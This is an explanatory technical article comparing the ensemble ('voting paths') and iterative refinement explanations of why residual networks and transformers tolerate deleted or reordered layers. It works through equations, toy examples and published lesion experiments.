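# Voting paths or iterative refinement: why residual networks tolerate missing layers

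## A missing layer does little harm, and two explanations of why

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design for image recognition in 2015, and the transformers behind today's language models also use it. Researchers can usually remove one layer from a trained residual network without retraining it, and the network still classifies images or predicts text almost as well as before. Researchers call this removal a lesion.

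Since 2016, researchers have explained this tolerance in two ways. In one explanation, many fairly independent computations run through the network side by side and their results add up like votes, so removing a layer removes only some of the votes. In the other, the layers make successive corrections to one shared estimate, so removing a layer removes one correction. Both explanations predict that removing a single layer does little harm, which is partly why the dispute has lasted. They differ on whether a layer would still do the same thing if the layers before it had done something else.

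### The parts of a residual network

Inside the network, the input is represented as a vector, a list of numbers that can have several thousand entries. A layer is a module that reads the current vector and adds its output to it. In image networks, the module usually consists of convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) and a simple nonlinear function. In a transformer, it consists of an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Papers on image networks often call the module a block, while papers on transformers usually call it a layer.

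The update rule is the same for both:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state that layer $\ell$ receives, $f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ is the layer's output, or update, and $h_\ell$ is the state that goes on to the next layer. The new state is the old state plus the update. A lesion at layer $\ell$ deletes the second term, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$. Following the rule through all $L$ layers gives

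$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

so the final state is the starting vector plus every update along the way. This running total is the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a communication channel: layers read from it, compute something locally and write the result back by addition, which lets information persist across many layers.

Each layer computes its update from a state that already contains all the earlier updates, so the terms in the sum are not separate contributions. Changing what layer 3 adds may also change what layers 4, 5 and 6 add. Much of the dispute is about how much the later updates change.

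The state is usually normalised before a layer uses it, typically by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. The layer receives this rescaled copy, while the stream keeps the original sum. An update of a given size therefore makes up a smaller share of a layer's input once the stream has grown large. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, uses averages and spreads fixed by training. Transformers instead compute the scale from each state, so removing one update also slightly changes the scale of all the others in the input to later layers.

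After the last layer, a readout turns the final state into a prediction. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) studies image networks whose readout normalises the state, sets negative values to zero, averages over image positions, applies a linear map that yields one score per category, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. A language model's readout is simpler. It normalises the state, applies a linear map that yields one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and applies softmax. Because applying a linear map to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results, a researcher who holds the normalisation's scale fixed can split each token's score into one share per update.

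Loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer, averaged over many cases. Work on language models often reports perplexity, the exponential of that loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured a perplexity of 19.3, a loss of about 2.96, on Wikipedia text for the intact Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. They express damage as the perplexity after an intervention divided by the perplexity before it. If perplexity doubles, the loss has risen by about 0.69, whatever the starting point. Work on image classifiers more often reports the error rate. The baseline is guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time on a test with ten equally common categories.

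### Why the tolerance is surprising

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers one at a time from two image networks trained on the same task. Most single deletions made no noticeable difference to the residual network, but every deletion reduced VGG, a plain network whose layers replace their input, to guessing. The VGG result fits the traditional picture of a deep network, in which early layers detect edges, the next ones assemble edges into shapes, and later ones assemble shapes into objects. If every layer worked this way, removing one should ruin everything after it, because the next layer would receive a kind of input it had never met in training.

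Shortly before residual networks appeared, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) observed the same tolerance in *Training Very Deep Networks*, when they shut off single layers in 50-layer highway networks. These are close relatives of residual networks in which learned gates set how much of the input each layer copies and how much it transforms. The tolerance has limits. Layers that change the size of the state matter more than their neighbours, and Kim and Lim found that removing a run of the earliest layers can wreck a language model.

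Perhaps the layers that nobody misses are simply idle. That would dissolve the puzzle, but it fits poorly with the rest of the evidence. Residual networks generally improve as their designers add layers, which Veit and colleagues treat as half of the puzzle: depth helps, yet hardly any particular layer seems necessary. Srivastava and colleagues considered the same objection for highway networks and answered that deep, narrow ones match or beat wide, shallow networks of another type, which they could not do if their layers performed no useful computation. (That answer covers the stack as a whole. It leaves room for a few idle layers.)

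Similarity between states is also weak evidence that layers are idle. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, devised a score for how many distinct states a language model passes through. It ranges from 1, when all states are alike, to the number of layers, $L$, when they are all unrelated. Models with seven billion parameters or more scored between 1.15 and 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 layers. But a network whose updates were equally large and had nothing in common would score only $2L/(L+1)$, or about 1.94 at 32 layers, because each state contains the whole of the previous one. Most of the models scored below this reference. Gahtan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to similarity between updates, and warn against interpreting it as unused depth.

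### Voting and refinement

The ensemble explanation is based on the many paths that data can take through a residual network. At every layer, data can pass through the module or skip it, so each added layer doubles the number of paths. Deleting a layer removes the half of the paths that run through its module and leaves the other half intact. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it. Veit and colleagues proposed that the paths behave like the members of an ensemble, a set of networks that are trained separately and whose predictions are averaged. But the paths of a residual network share modules and train together, so their independence has to be shown by experiment and can't be inferred from the architecture alone. Veit and colleagues concluded from their lesion experiments that the paths "do not strongly depend on each other". The published version of their paper has a more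 cautious title, in which residual networks only "behave like" ensembles.

The refinement explanation comes from a paper about the brain. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) asked how residual networks with up to 1,202 layers could resemble a visual pathway with about half a dozen areas. They pointed out that a residual network whose layers all share the same weights is exactly a recurrent network, which applies a single operation to its own state repeatedly. A shallow recurrent system could therefore perform the same computation as a very deep network. They conjectured that very deep networks succeed mainly because they model this kind of repeated computation efficiently.

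Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, used this idea to explain why lesions do little harm. In their account, the first layer in a group produces a rough estimate of some set of features, and the layers after it refine the estimate of those same features. They reproduce other researchers' visualisation of the nine image patches that most strongly activated one filter in an early layer. Three showed light sources and six showed specular highlights, the bright reflections on shiny surfaces. Two layers later, eight of the top nine showed highlights, so the filter had become better at detecting the same feature. On this reading, a lesion makes the next layer's input somewhat noisier but doesn't change which features it represents, so the next layer can still use it.

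Greff and colleagues also objected to the ensemble reading because counting the surviving paths does not explain how a layer on one of them keeps working when its input changes. Veit and colleagues had noted that every layer receives a mixture of signals from all the possible routes before it. This only partly answers the objection, because in ordinary training no layer receives a mixture with an earlier layer's contribution missing. Greff and colleagues concede that the refinement reading has a weakness too, since a network could learn refinements that only work in a particular order, and removing a layer would then do more damage.

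Neither explanation rules out the compositional reading. Greff and colleagues call this reading the representation view and trace it to Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 work on vision. They give up only the assumption that every layer forms a new level. In their account, the level changes between groups of layers, where an image network changes the size of its state. A standard transformer's state keeps the same width throughout, so the architecture doesn't show where one level would end and the next begin.

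Jastrzębski and colleagues gave the dispute its usual form by describing two schools of thought about residual networks, an ensemble view and an "unrolled iterative estimation" view. They said both might help explain the networks' success. Their own work developed the refinement view, though in their experiments the first few layers tended to build new representations and the later ones tended to refine them.

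Later papers use these labels differently. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues that composition poorly describes most layers in large language models on most data. The remaining candidates are "ensemble averaging" and "procedural assembly", which is closely related to refinement. Kim and Lim cite both schools together for the possibility that layers act as "nearly independent refinements". That phrase blurs the disagreement, because a correction must depend on the estimate it corrects, while a vote can be independent of other votes.

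### What hangs on the choice

Researchers who try to understand a network from its parts need to know whether each layer contributes something of its own. In the voting explanation it does, at least approximately, so they can assess a layer in isolation. In the refinement explanation, a layer's contribution depends on what remains to be refined after the earlier layers.

A toy network with four layers illustrates the difference. Its state is a single number that starts at 0 and should reach 10. In one version, each layer adds a fixed amount regardless of the state, which is voting in its simplest form. In the other, each layer adds half of the remaining distance to 10. With suitable fixed amounts, both versions go through the same states as long as no layer is missing.

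| | Intact, either version | Layer 2 removed, fixed amounts | Layer 2 removed, halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 adds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Layer 2 adds | 2.5 | – | – |
| Layer 3 adds | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Layer 4 adds | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Final state | 9.375 | 6.875 | 8.75 |

With fixed amounts, removing layer 2 lowers the final value by exactly the amount that layer added. With halving, the loss is only a quarter of what layer 2 added, because the later layers have a larger gap to close and so add more. In the halving version, the size of a layer's update doesn't predict the damage from removing it. Removing any single layer leaves a final value of 8.75, although layer 1 adds eight times as much as layer 4 in the intact network.

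Kim and Lim test real transformers for this kind of dependence. They compute a later layer's update with and without an earlier layer's update in the stream, and take the difference. For layers 2 and 3 of the toy network, the difference is zero with fixed amounts and 1.25 in magnitude with halving. A non-zero difference does not establish refinement, because a layer that built a new representation from its predecessor's would also depend on that predecessor. Kim and Lim point out that a layer may interact weakly with the others and still make a large contribution alone, so removing it could do harm even if the difference is near zero. The ensemble reading therefore explains the tolerance only if the votes are numerous and individually small as well as independent.

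The same problem affects ablation, the common method of removing a part and using the resulting damage to measure what it does. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, cautions that later layers can compensate for the removal of earlier ones, and that interpretations based on ablation have to allow for this. A small drop in performance may mean either that the removed layer did little or that it did a good deal and later layers compensated.

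## What each explanation claims in equations, and where they coincide

The paths in the ensemble reading come from substituting the update rule into itself until only the starting vector is left. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, the published version of their paper, do this for three layers:

$$h_3 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2\big(h_0 + f_1(h_0)\big) + f_3\Big(h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2\big(h_0 + f_1(h_0)\big)\Big)$$

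The starting vector $h_0$ occurs eight times on the right-hand side, once for each path. The first occurrence corresponds to the path that skips all three modules, and the last, in the innermost bracket, to the path that goes through all of them. Each module doubles the number of paths, so $n$ modules give $2^n$. Most paths have medium length, because there are far more ways to choose about half of the modules than to choose nearly all or nearly none. In a network with 54 modules, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 of them.

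Each lesion halves that number, so ten lesions in the 54-layer network leave $2^{44}$ paths out of $2^{54}$, or about one in a thousand. These counts hold for any residual network, whatever its layers compute, so they don't measure how much each path contributes.

### When the paths add up

The equation contains $h_0$ eight times but adds only four terms, the starting vector and three updates. Splitting the updates further works only if a layer's response to a sum equals the sum of its responses to the parts. Suppose a module replaces negative numbers with zero and receives 3 from the input and −2 from layer 1. It outputs 1, because the total is 1. If it received the two numbers separately, it would output 3 and 0, which add up to 3, and neither path alone accounts for the difference of 2.

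Linear layers don't have this problem. If each module multiplies the state by a matrix, so that $f_\ell(h) = A_\ell h$, the three-layer network becomes

$$h_3 = (I + A_3)(I + A_2)(I + A_1)h_0 = (I + A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_2A_1 + A_3A_1 + A_3A_2 + A_3A_2A_1)\,h_0$$

There are now eight terms, one per path, and deleting layer 2 removes exactly the four that contain $A_2$. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version, with $2^L$ terms for $L$ linear layers, and explains that nonlinear modules prevent this expansion. In a real network, a later layer receives the sum of the earlier layers' contributions, and the paths interact inside that layer.

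Veit and colleagues don't claim that the output is a sum over separate paths, and they explicitly say that residual networks are not strict ensembles. But it is easy to assume such a sum by mistake. A commenter on *The residual expansion*, a LessWrong post, objected to such a sum for transformers because their modules are nonlinear, and added that one can separate the paths in the unravelled view without claiming that the output is their sum.

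The path sum is exact for the gradient (the derivative of the output with respect to the input), even in a nonlinear network, as Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote. This follows from the chain rule, which multiplies one matrix per layer. Veit and colleagues measured gradients along single paths and found that they shrink roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. But a gradient describes very small changes around the intact network's states. Deleting a layer can be a large change, which would alter the later layers' matrices.

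Chen and colleagues object that studies of a network's built-in paths, among them Veit's and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), often make unrealistic assumptions about the model. Their own method replaces each nonlinear step with polynomial approximations around chosen points. This yields a term for every path plus a remainder. In general the remainder does not vanish as the polynomials become more detailed, so they describe the result as a way of rewriting the network and not as an approximation to it. (In their experiments the remainder was sometimes small.)

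Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, tested the literal version of the averaging idea. They switched the layers of two trained image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, on and off in every possible combination. These networks have eight and sixteen layers in the sense used here (the names count individual convolutions), which gives 256 and 65,536 subnetworks. If each layer added a fixed vote, averaging the subnetworks' scores would keep half of every vote, and rescaling would nearly restore the full network's scores. For ResNet-18, the best rescaling left a relative error of 0.96. The average had the same top category as the full network for only 0.6% of images.

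This result rules out a plain average over subnetworks, at least in these two models. It is weaker evidence about single lesions, because a typical subnetwork in the average is missing half the layers and is probably badly damaged.

### Interactions and the size of updates

Yan and colleagues also found an exact way to split the output. For two layers, the interaction is the output with both switched on, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. It is zero if each layer adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. The general formula for a set $S$ of layers is

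$$\Delta_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the output when only the layers in $T$ are on. Adding up $\Delta_S$ over all sets gives back the full output. Fixed votes would produce non-zero terms only for single layers. In ResNet-18, the squared terms were largest in total for groups of five layers, and groups of up to three accounted for only about 14%. In ResNet-34 the peak was at ten. The formula starts from a network with every layer switched off, however, so these numbers describe interactions across the whole range of damage and may overstate those near the intact network.

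A related expansion is more informative about what an interaction is. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every update by a factor $\lambda$ and sort the terms by powers of $\lambda$:

$$h_n = h_0 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(h_0) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} f_j'(h_0)\, f_i(h_0) + \mathcal{O}(\lambda^3)$$

The first sum is the voting part, because each layer in it acts on the starting vector independently of the others. In the second, $f_j'$ is the derivative of layer $j$'s module, so each term is the change in a later layer's update caused by an earlier layer's update. Dherin and Munn say the formula verifies the ensemble perspective, with each successive power of $\lambda$ forming a larger ensemble of more complex models. They add that the analogy with ordinary ensembles is not exact because the paths share parameters.

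That conclusion is too strong here, because the expansion applies to any sufficiently smooth residual network, including one that refines an estimate. In a refining network, the second sum would oppose the first, because a later layer has less to add once an earlier one has removed part of the error. The dispute depends on the size and direction of the second-order terms, which the formula does not determine.

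Interactions between layers can substantially change where the network ends up, even when each update is small. Yan and colleagues prove that, for smooth layers, an interaction among $k$ layers shrinks at least as fast as $\lambda^k$, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the depth. For example, if 100 layers each close 1% of the remaining distance to a target, $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original distance remains. If the layers instead contributed independently, each adding 1% of the original distance, they would reach the target exactly.

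Trained networks also seem to need updates of the right size. When Yan and colleagues shrank all the updates in ResNet-18 to 80% of their normal size, the interactions moved towards smaller groups, but the top category changed for 27% of images. At 50%, it changed for about 95%.

### Refinement as estimation and as descent

Greff and colleagues state the refinement reading in the language of statistics. Let $A$ be the value that a feature is converging towards within a group of layers, and let $a_k$ be the value of that feature after layer $k$. Their condition is

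$$\mathbb{E}[a_k - A] = 0$$

where the average runs over inputs. Every layer's state is then an unbiased estimate of the same feature: it may be wrong for a particular image, but it is right on average. Subtracting the condition for one layer from the condition for the next shows that the updates must average to zero. Refinement also requires the spread of the errors to fall from layer to layer, and Greff and colleagues found roughly this pattern in most of a 50-layer image network.

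The condition is weaker than it looks because errors in opposite directions on different inputs cancel. Even a layer that replaced the feature with unrelated values could satisfy it, if those values had the right average. Greff and colleagues describe zero-mean updates as a reasonable assumption, especially with batch normalisation, so a network may meet this part of the definition for reasons that have little to do with refinement. The argument therefore depends more on the falling spread.

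Jastrzębski and colleagues start from the loss instead. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss when the readout is applied to a state $h$. If the last update is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}) + f_L(h_{L-1}) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}) + \mathcal{O}\big(\lVert f_L \rVert^2\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The middle term is negative when the update makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with it. Expanding the earlier states in the same way gives one such term per layer:

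$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{\ell=i+1}^{L} f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{\ell-1})$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, which it can do by making the terms in the sum negative. So training favours updates that point against the gradient, like the steps an optimiser takes to improve a guess. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the updates and the gradient in trained image networks and found it was negative, as predicted.

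The small-update condition matters because a step in the right direction can still be too long. Suppose the state is a single number at distance $g$ from its target, and the loss is half the squared distance. An update of $g/2$ toward the target lowers the loss by $\tfrac{3}{8}g^2$, while the first-order estimate of the decrease is $\tfrac{1}{2}g^2$. For an update of $2g$, the first-order estimate is $2g^2$, but the loss doesn't change because the state ends up equally far from the target on the other side.

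The derivation also allows layers to do quite different things, as long as each one reduces the loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues are stricter elsewhere in the paper, where they say a truly iterative procedure has to apply the same function each time.

### Boosting sits between the two

Boosting builds a strong classifier by training weak ones in sequence, each time giving more weight to the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and then taking a weighted vote. In the ordinary version, every weak classifier receives the original input, so removing one after training leaves the others' outputs unchanged, as the ensemble reading requires. But training each one to correct its predecessors' mistakes sounds much more like refinement.

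Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, carry this over to residual networks. They attach an auxiliary linear classifier to the state after each layer, with output $o_\ell$ and a scale $\alpha_\ell$, and define the layer's weak classifier as the change $\alpha_\ell o_\ell - \alpha_{\ell-1} o_{\ell-1}$. Adding up these changes cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the network's final output times a constant. Such sums cancel for any sequence of numbers, so the identity alone is not evidence that the layers vote.

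The substance is in their condition on learning. Let $r_\ell$ measure how well the classifier after layer $\ell$ agrees with the correct labels on the weighted examples, where 1 is perfect agreement. Huang and colleagues require that

$$\frac{r_\ell^2 - r_{\ell-1}^2}{1 - r_{\ell-1}^2} \ge \gamma^2$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. In other words, each layer has to close at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1. Under this condition (and a further one, that successive classifiers don't work against each other) they prove that the training error falls exponentially with depth.

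Shrinking the remaining gap by a fixed fraction at each layer is a form of iterative refinement. Each module also takes the previous layer's state as input instead of the original input, so removing a layer changes what later layers receive. Huang and colleagues say that a residual network is not a naive weighted ensemble, because its layers combine features, whereas ordinary boosting combines predictions. Their guarantee covers networks trained one layer at a time, but ordinary training adjusts all the layers together.

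Other researchers have linked boosting to either refinement or voting. Jastrzębski and colleagues link it to refinement, because an update that points against the loss gradient resembles a step of gradient boosting. Dherin and Munn compare Huang's sum to the first-order term of their own expansion, which is the voting part. That comparison is loose, because Huang's modules take as input states that already contain every earlier update and all the resulting interactions.

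### Ten layers built both ways

In a simple example, a ten-layer network's state is a single number that starts at 0 and should reach 1. In the voting version, each layer adds a tenth of the target plus independent noise, regardless of what other layers have added. This matches the definition of ensemble averaging in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, where the contributions have the same mean but different errors, which partly cancel. In the refining version, each layer adds half of the remaining gap to the target, without noise.

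**Deleting a layer.** Suppose the noise in each vote has a standard deviation of 0.03. The intact voting network then has a typical error of $0.03\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.095. With one layer missing, the votes add up to 0.9 on average, which multiplying by 10/9 corrects. Normalisation before the readout might do roughly this, and a classifier that only compares scores may not need it. The multiplication also scales up the nine remaining noise terms, so the error variance rises by a factor of 10/9 and the typical error becomes 0.100. In the refining network, the error rises from $2^{-10}$, about 0.001, to $2^{-9}$, about 0.002. In both networks, the effect is the same whichever layer is missing.

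Removing a layer does proportionally more damage to the refining network, because it doubles the error, but the error is so small that doubling it hardly matters. If the network had only two layers, removing one would raise its error from 0.25 to 0.5.

Reordering the layers changes neither network's output, because one network adds up its layers' contributions, which gives the same total in any order, and the other's refining layers are all identical. Real refining layers need not be this interchangeable, which is the weakness Greff and colleagues concede.

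**Watching the later layers.** As in the four-layer example, deleting a layer leaves later updates unchanged in the voting network but doubles them in the refining network. Deleting layer 1 from the refining network removes an update of 0.5, and the other nine layers make up all but 0.001 of it. No layer follows layer 10 to make up for its deletion, but its update was only 0.001.

**Repeating a layer.** Running a voting layer twice counts its vote twice. After rescaling, this raises the error variance by about 7%, because the repeated noise averages out less well. Running a refining layer twice halves the remaining error, from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-11}$.

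If all layers run on the same starting value, the voting network gives the same sum as before. In the refining network, each of the ten layers adds 0.5, so the state ends at 5. This is four units past the target, though the state started only one unit away.

This last difference depends on the step size and on how many layers run in parallel. If each layer closed a tenth of the gap instead of half, two layers in sequence would leave 81% of it and two in parallel would leave 80%. With ten layers, running them in sequence would leave 35%, while running them in parallel would reach the target exactly. A network can therefore refine in small steps and still pass a test that runs a few layers in parallel.

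Several of the formal conditions also don't distinguish the two networks. Suppose the target is 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, and the layers push the state toward the correct value. The errors in both networks then average to zero after every layer, and their spread falls with depth, so both satisfy Greff's condition. If the target is 1 for every input, both violate it, because the state falls short on average until the end. In both networks, the updates also point against the loss gradient, at least while the noise is small. But the refining update is always half the negative gradient of the squared loss used earlier, so it shrinks as the state approaches the target, while a vote stays the same size.

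The refining network also shows that an exact path sum doesn't imply voting. Each layer multiplies the gap between the state and the target by $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is a linear operation on the gap. Expanding $(1 - \tfrac{1}{2})^{10}$ gives 1,024 terms, one per path, whose absolute values add up to about 58. The terms alternate in sign with the number of modules on the path and cancel almost completely, leaving $2^{-10}$. The paths add up exactly as the linear formula requires, but none of them is an estimate of the target on its own.

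The interactions Yan and colleagues measured don't match either toy network. The voting network has only single-layer terms. In the refining network, each extra layer in a group halves the interaction, and the squared terms for pairs have the largest total. In the two trained networks, the average squared interaction grew with the size of the group. This growth may come from layers building new representations, or just from the strange states that arise when most of a network is switched off.

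### A network that does both

The two readings overlap completely in at least one case. Suppose each layer produces its own noisy estimate $v_k$ of the whole target, and the state moves part of the way towards it:

$$h_k = h_{k-1} + \frac{v_k - h_{k-1}}{k}$$

The first layer sets the state to $v_1$. The second moves it halfway to $v_2$, giving $(v_1 + v_2)/2$. After $k$ layers, the state is the plain average of the first $k$ estimates. The final state is therefore an equal vote, and each step corrects a shared estimate. If the estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the state is unbiased after every layer and its error variance is $\sigma^2/k$.

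Greff and colleagues' own derivation of the highway layer leads to this network. They look for the unbiased combination of an old estimate and a new one that has the smallest variance. If the errors are independent, the weight on the new estimate is the old estimate's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. After $k-1$ equally reliable votes, the old estimate has variance $\sigma^2/(k-1)$ and the new one has variance $\sigma^2$, so the new estimate gets a weight of exactly $1/k$.

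When its layers are changed, this network behaves partly like refinement and partly like voting. If layer 5 of 10 is missing, the later layers change their updates and make up for half of the missing one, as in refinement. But running layer 10 twice raises the error variance by about 9%, as in voting, because the layer adds no new information the second time. If every layer takes the starting value of 0 as its input, the updates add up to almost three times the target. Reordering harms neither of the pure versions but can seriously damage this network, because layer 1 replaces the whole state with its own estimate, and moving it to the end discards the other nine votes.

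The choice between voting and refinement combines two separate questions. The first is whether a layer's update depends on the current state, and the second is whether the error falls because independent mistakes cancel or because each update moves the state in a direction that reduces the error. Pure voting and pure refinement differ on both, while the running mean has updates that depend on the state but also relies on cancellation.

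### What each test can separate

*Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) derives from both readings the same mild effect of deleting a layer. The table compares the readings on other tests, using the ten-layer networks. A "yes" in the last column means that the pure versions give different predictions, though a trained network may match neither. A changed update after a lesion is evidence for refinement only if it offsets the damage. Training networks of different depths only partly separates the two readings, because refinement along a smooth path can also make the loss fall as a power of depth.

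| Test | Voting | Refinement | Running mean | Separates voting from refinement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one layer | Slightly larger error | Slightly larger error | Slightly larger error | No |
| Delete several layers | Error grows gradually | Error grows gradually | Error grows gradually | No |
| Reorder the layers | No change | No change if the layers are alike | Harm, severe if layer 1 moves to the end | No |
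| Read a prediction from each state | Improves with depth | Improves with depth | Improves with depth | Hardly |
| Compare updates with the loss gradient | Mostly against it | Against it | Against it on average | No |
| Measure later updates after a deletion | No change | They grow and offset most of an early loss | They offset part of the loss | Yes |
| Repeat a layer | One vote counts twice, slight harm | Error shrinks | One vote counts for more, slight harm | Yes |
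| Run many layers on the same input | No change | Overshoots if the steps are large | Overshoots | Yes, for large groups or steps |
| Train networks of different depths | Error variance falls as 1/depth | Error falls exponentially, or as a power of depth | Error variance falls as 1/depth | In part |

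## Experiments that delete or reorder layers

Deleting layers is the most direct test of a residual network's tolerance for missing layers, but the toy networks suggest that deletion alone can't distinguish voting from refinement. Experiments on trained networks are somewhat more informative, because the damage varies greatly by layer and by task.

### Deleting and shuffling layers in image networks

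Veit and colleagues ran their main lesion experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They compared a 54-layer residual network (110 layers counting individual convolutions) with a 15-layer VGG. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that they could remove any one layer and still connect its neighbours. For ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they used a 66-layer residual network. They trained the networks in the standard way, without preparing them for missing layers.

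Deleting a single layer had little effect unless that layer reduced the image resolution. Deleting one of those raised the error modestly, even though Veit and colleagues left the resizing step in place. When they deleted several layers at random, the error rose smoothly from 6.1% in the intact network to around 20% after ten deletions, and performance dropped severely at twenty. They describe the loss up to ten deletions as slight, although the error had roughly tripled by then.

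They also shuffled the network by swapping random pairs of layers, except those that change the resolution. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 for the original order and falls as more pairs of layers are out of order. The error again rose smoothly with the disorder.

Veit and colleagues interpret the smooth decline as a sign of ensemble behaviour, because an ensemble's performance depends smoothly on its number of members. A refining network also gets worse gradually as it loses steps, so the smooth decline doesn't favour voting over refinement. The comparison with VGG is much stronger evidence, but only against the compositional reading.

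### Which paths carry the gradient

In the ensemble reading, the network consists of *shallow* paths, and Veit and colleagues tested this part separately. They ran images forward through the whole trained network, chose $k$ layers at random, and sent the gradient backwards through the modules of those layers and the skip connections of all the others. They took 1,000 such measurements for each $k$ and multiplied the average gradient size by the number of paths through $k$ modules. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of the paths.

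Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, offer a formula that helps to interpret this result. In their simplified model, each further module on a path multiplies the path's weight by a factor $\beta$. Longer paths are individually weaker if $\beta$ is below 1, but up to half the depth there are also more of them. In a very deep network, the total weight concentrates around paths whose length is a fraction

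$$\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

of the full depth. A value of $\beta = 1/4$ puts the peak at a fifth of the depth. The same calculation for 54 layers gives paths of 5 to 17 modules about 97% of the weight, which is close to what Veit and colleagues measured.

A purely refining network can have these weights. If each of 54 layers closes a quarter of the remaining gap to a target, a path through $k$ modules contributes $(-\tfrac{1}{4})^k$. As in the ten-layer example, these contributions mostly cancel, but measuring gradient size discards their signs. This network would therefore show the same pattern of short effective paths, even though none of its layers votes.

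Littwin and Wolf's main claim is that the effective paths get longer during training. With a common weight initialisation, $\beta$ starts below 1, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate. Training then raises $\beta$ by increasing the scale of the updates, mostly through a multiplier in batch normalisation. They argue that a residual network is easy to train because it starts effectively shallow, and that it gains capacity as its effective depth grows. If they are right, the network that Veit and colleagues measured after training must have started with even shorter effective paths.

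The evidence for this is fairly thin. Littwin and Wolf borrow their mathematics from spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets, and they assume that the nonlinear units switch on and off independently of each other. Their experiment on batch normalisation used a ten-layer network that sorted points into 50 artificial clusters, and the multipliers rose during training, as predicted. They also say that the network is "not a real ensemble" because its parts depend on each other. Their formula implies that a network should tolerate deletions less well later in training, because each layer lies on a larger share of the weighted paths as $\beta$ grows. Deleting layers could test this, but they did not delete any themselves.

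Veit and colleagues checked their result by training a new network in which only 23 randomly chosen layers were active in each batch of images. The average path goes through 11.5 of those layers, about the length of the effective paths. The new network's error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the ordinary one, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the network doesn't seem to need long paths during training.

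That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the 23 active layers still ran in sequence, each receiving a state that earlier ones had changed. The procedure also closely resembles stochastic depth, a training method that drops random layers. Greff and colleagues explain stochastic depth as training with a varying number of refinement steps, which discourages the steps from depending on each other. The retraining result therefore fits both the voting and the refinement readings.

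### How many paths survive a lesion

Veit and colleagues use the short paths to explain why ten deletions leave the network working. If $d$ of $n$ layers are missing, the fraction of paths of length $x$ that survive is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

since a path survives only if all $x$ of its modules are among the $n-d$ that remain. For the 54-layer network, this gives:

| Modules on the path | 1 layer deleted | 10 layers deleted | 20 layers deleted |
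|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |

Veit and colleagues conclude that many of the effective paths are still valid after ten deletions. This is true of the shortest ones, but the deletions remove about 90% of the paths with ten modules and nearly all of those with 17. However, they overstate the loss across all paths. They say that ten deletions leave roughly $10^{-6}$ of the paths, but the correct fraction is about $10^{-3}$. It would take twenty deletions to reach $10^{-6}$.

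The number of paths also predicts more tolerance to deletion than the network shows. Deleting twenty modules leaves $2^{34}$ paths, or about 17 billion. If these were independent votes, losing the rest would make no measurable difference, because averaging more than 17 billion votes would barely improve the result. The severe drop in performance after twenty deletions suggests that the paths carry much less independent information than their number implies, as expected when all of them are built from the same 54 modules.

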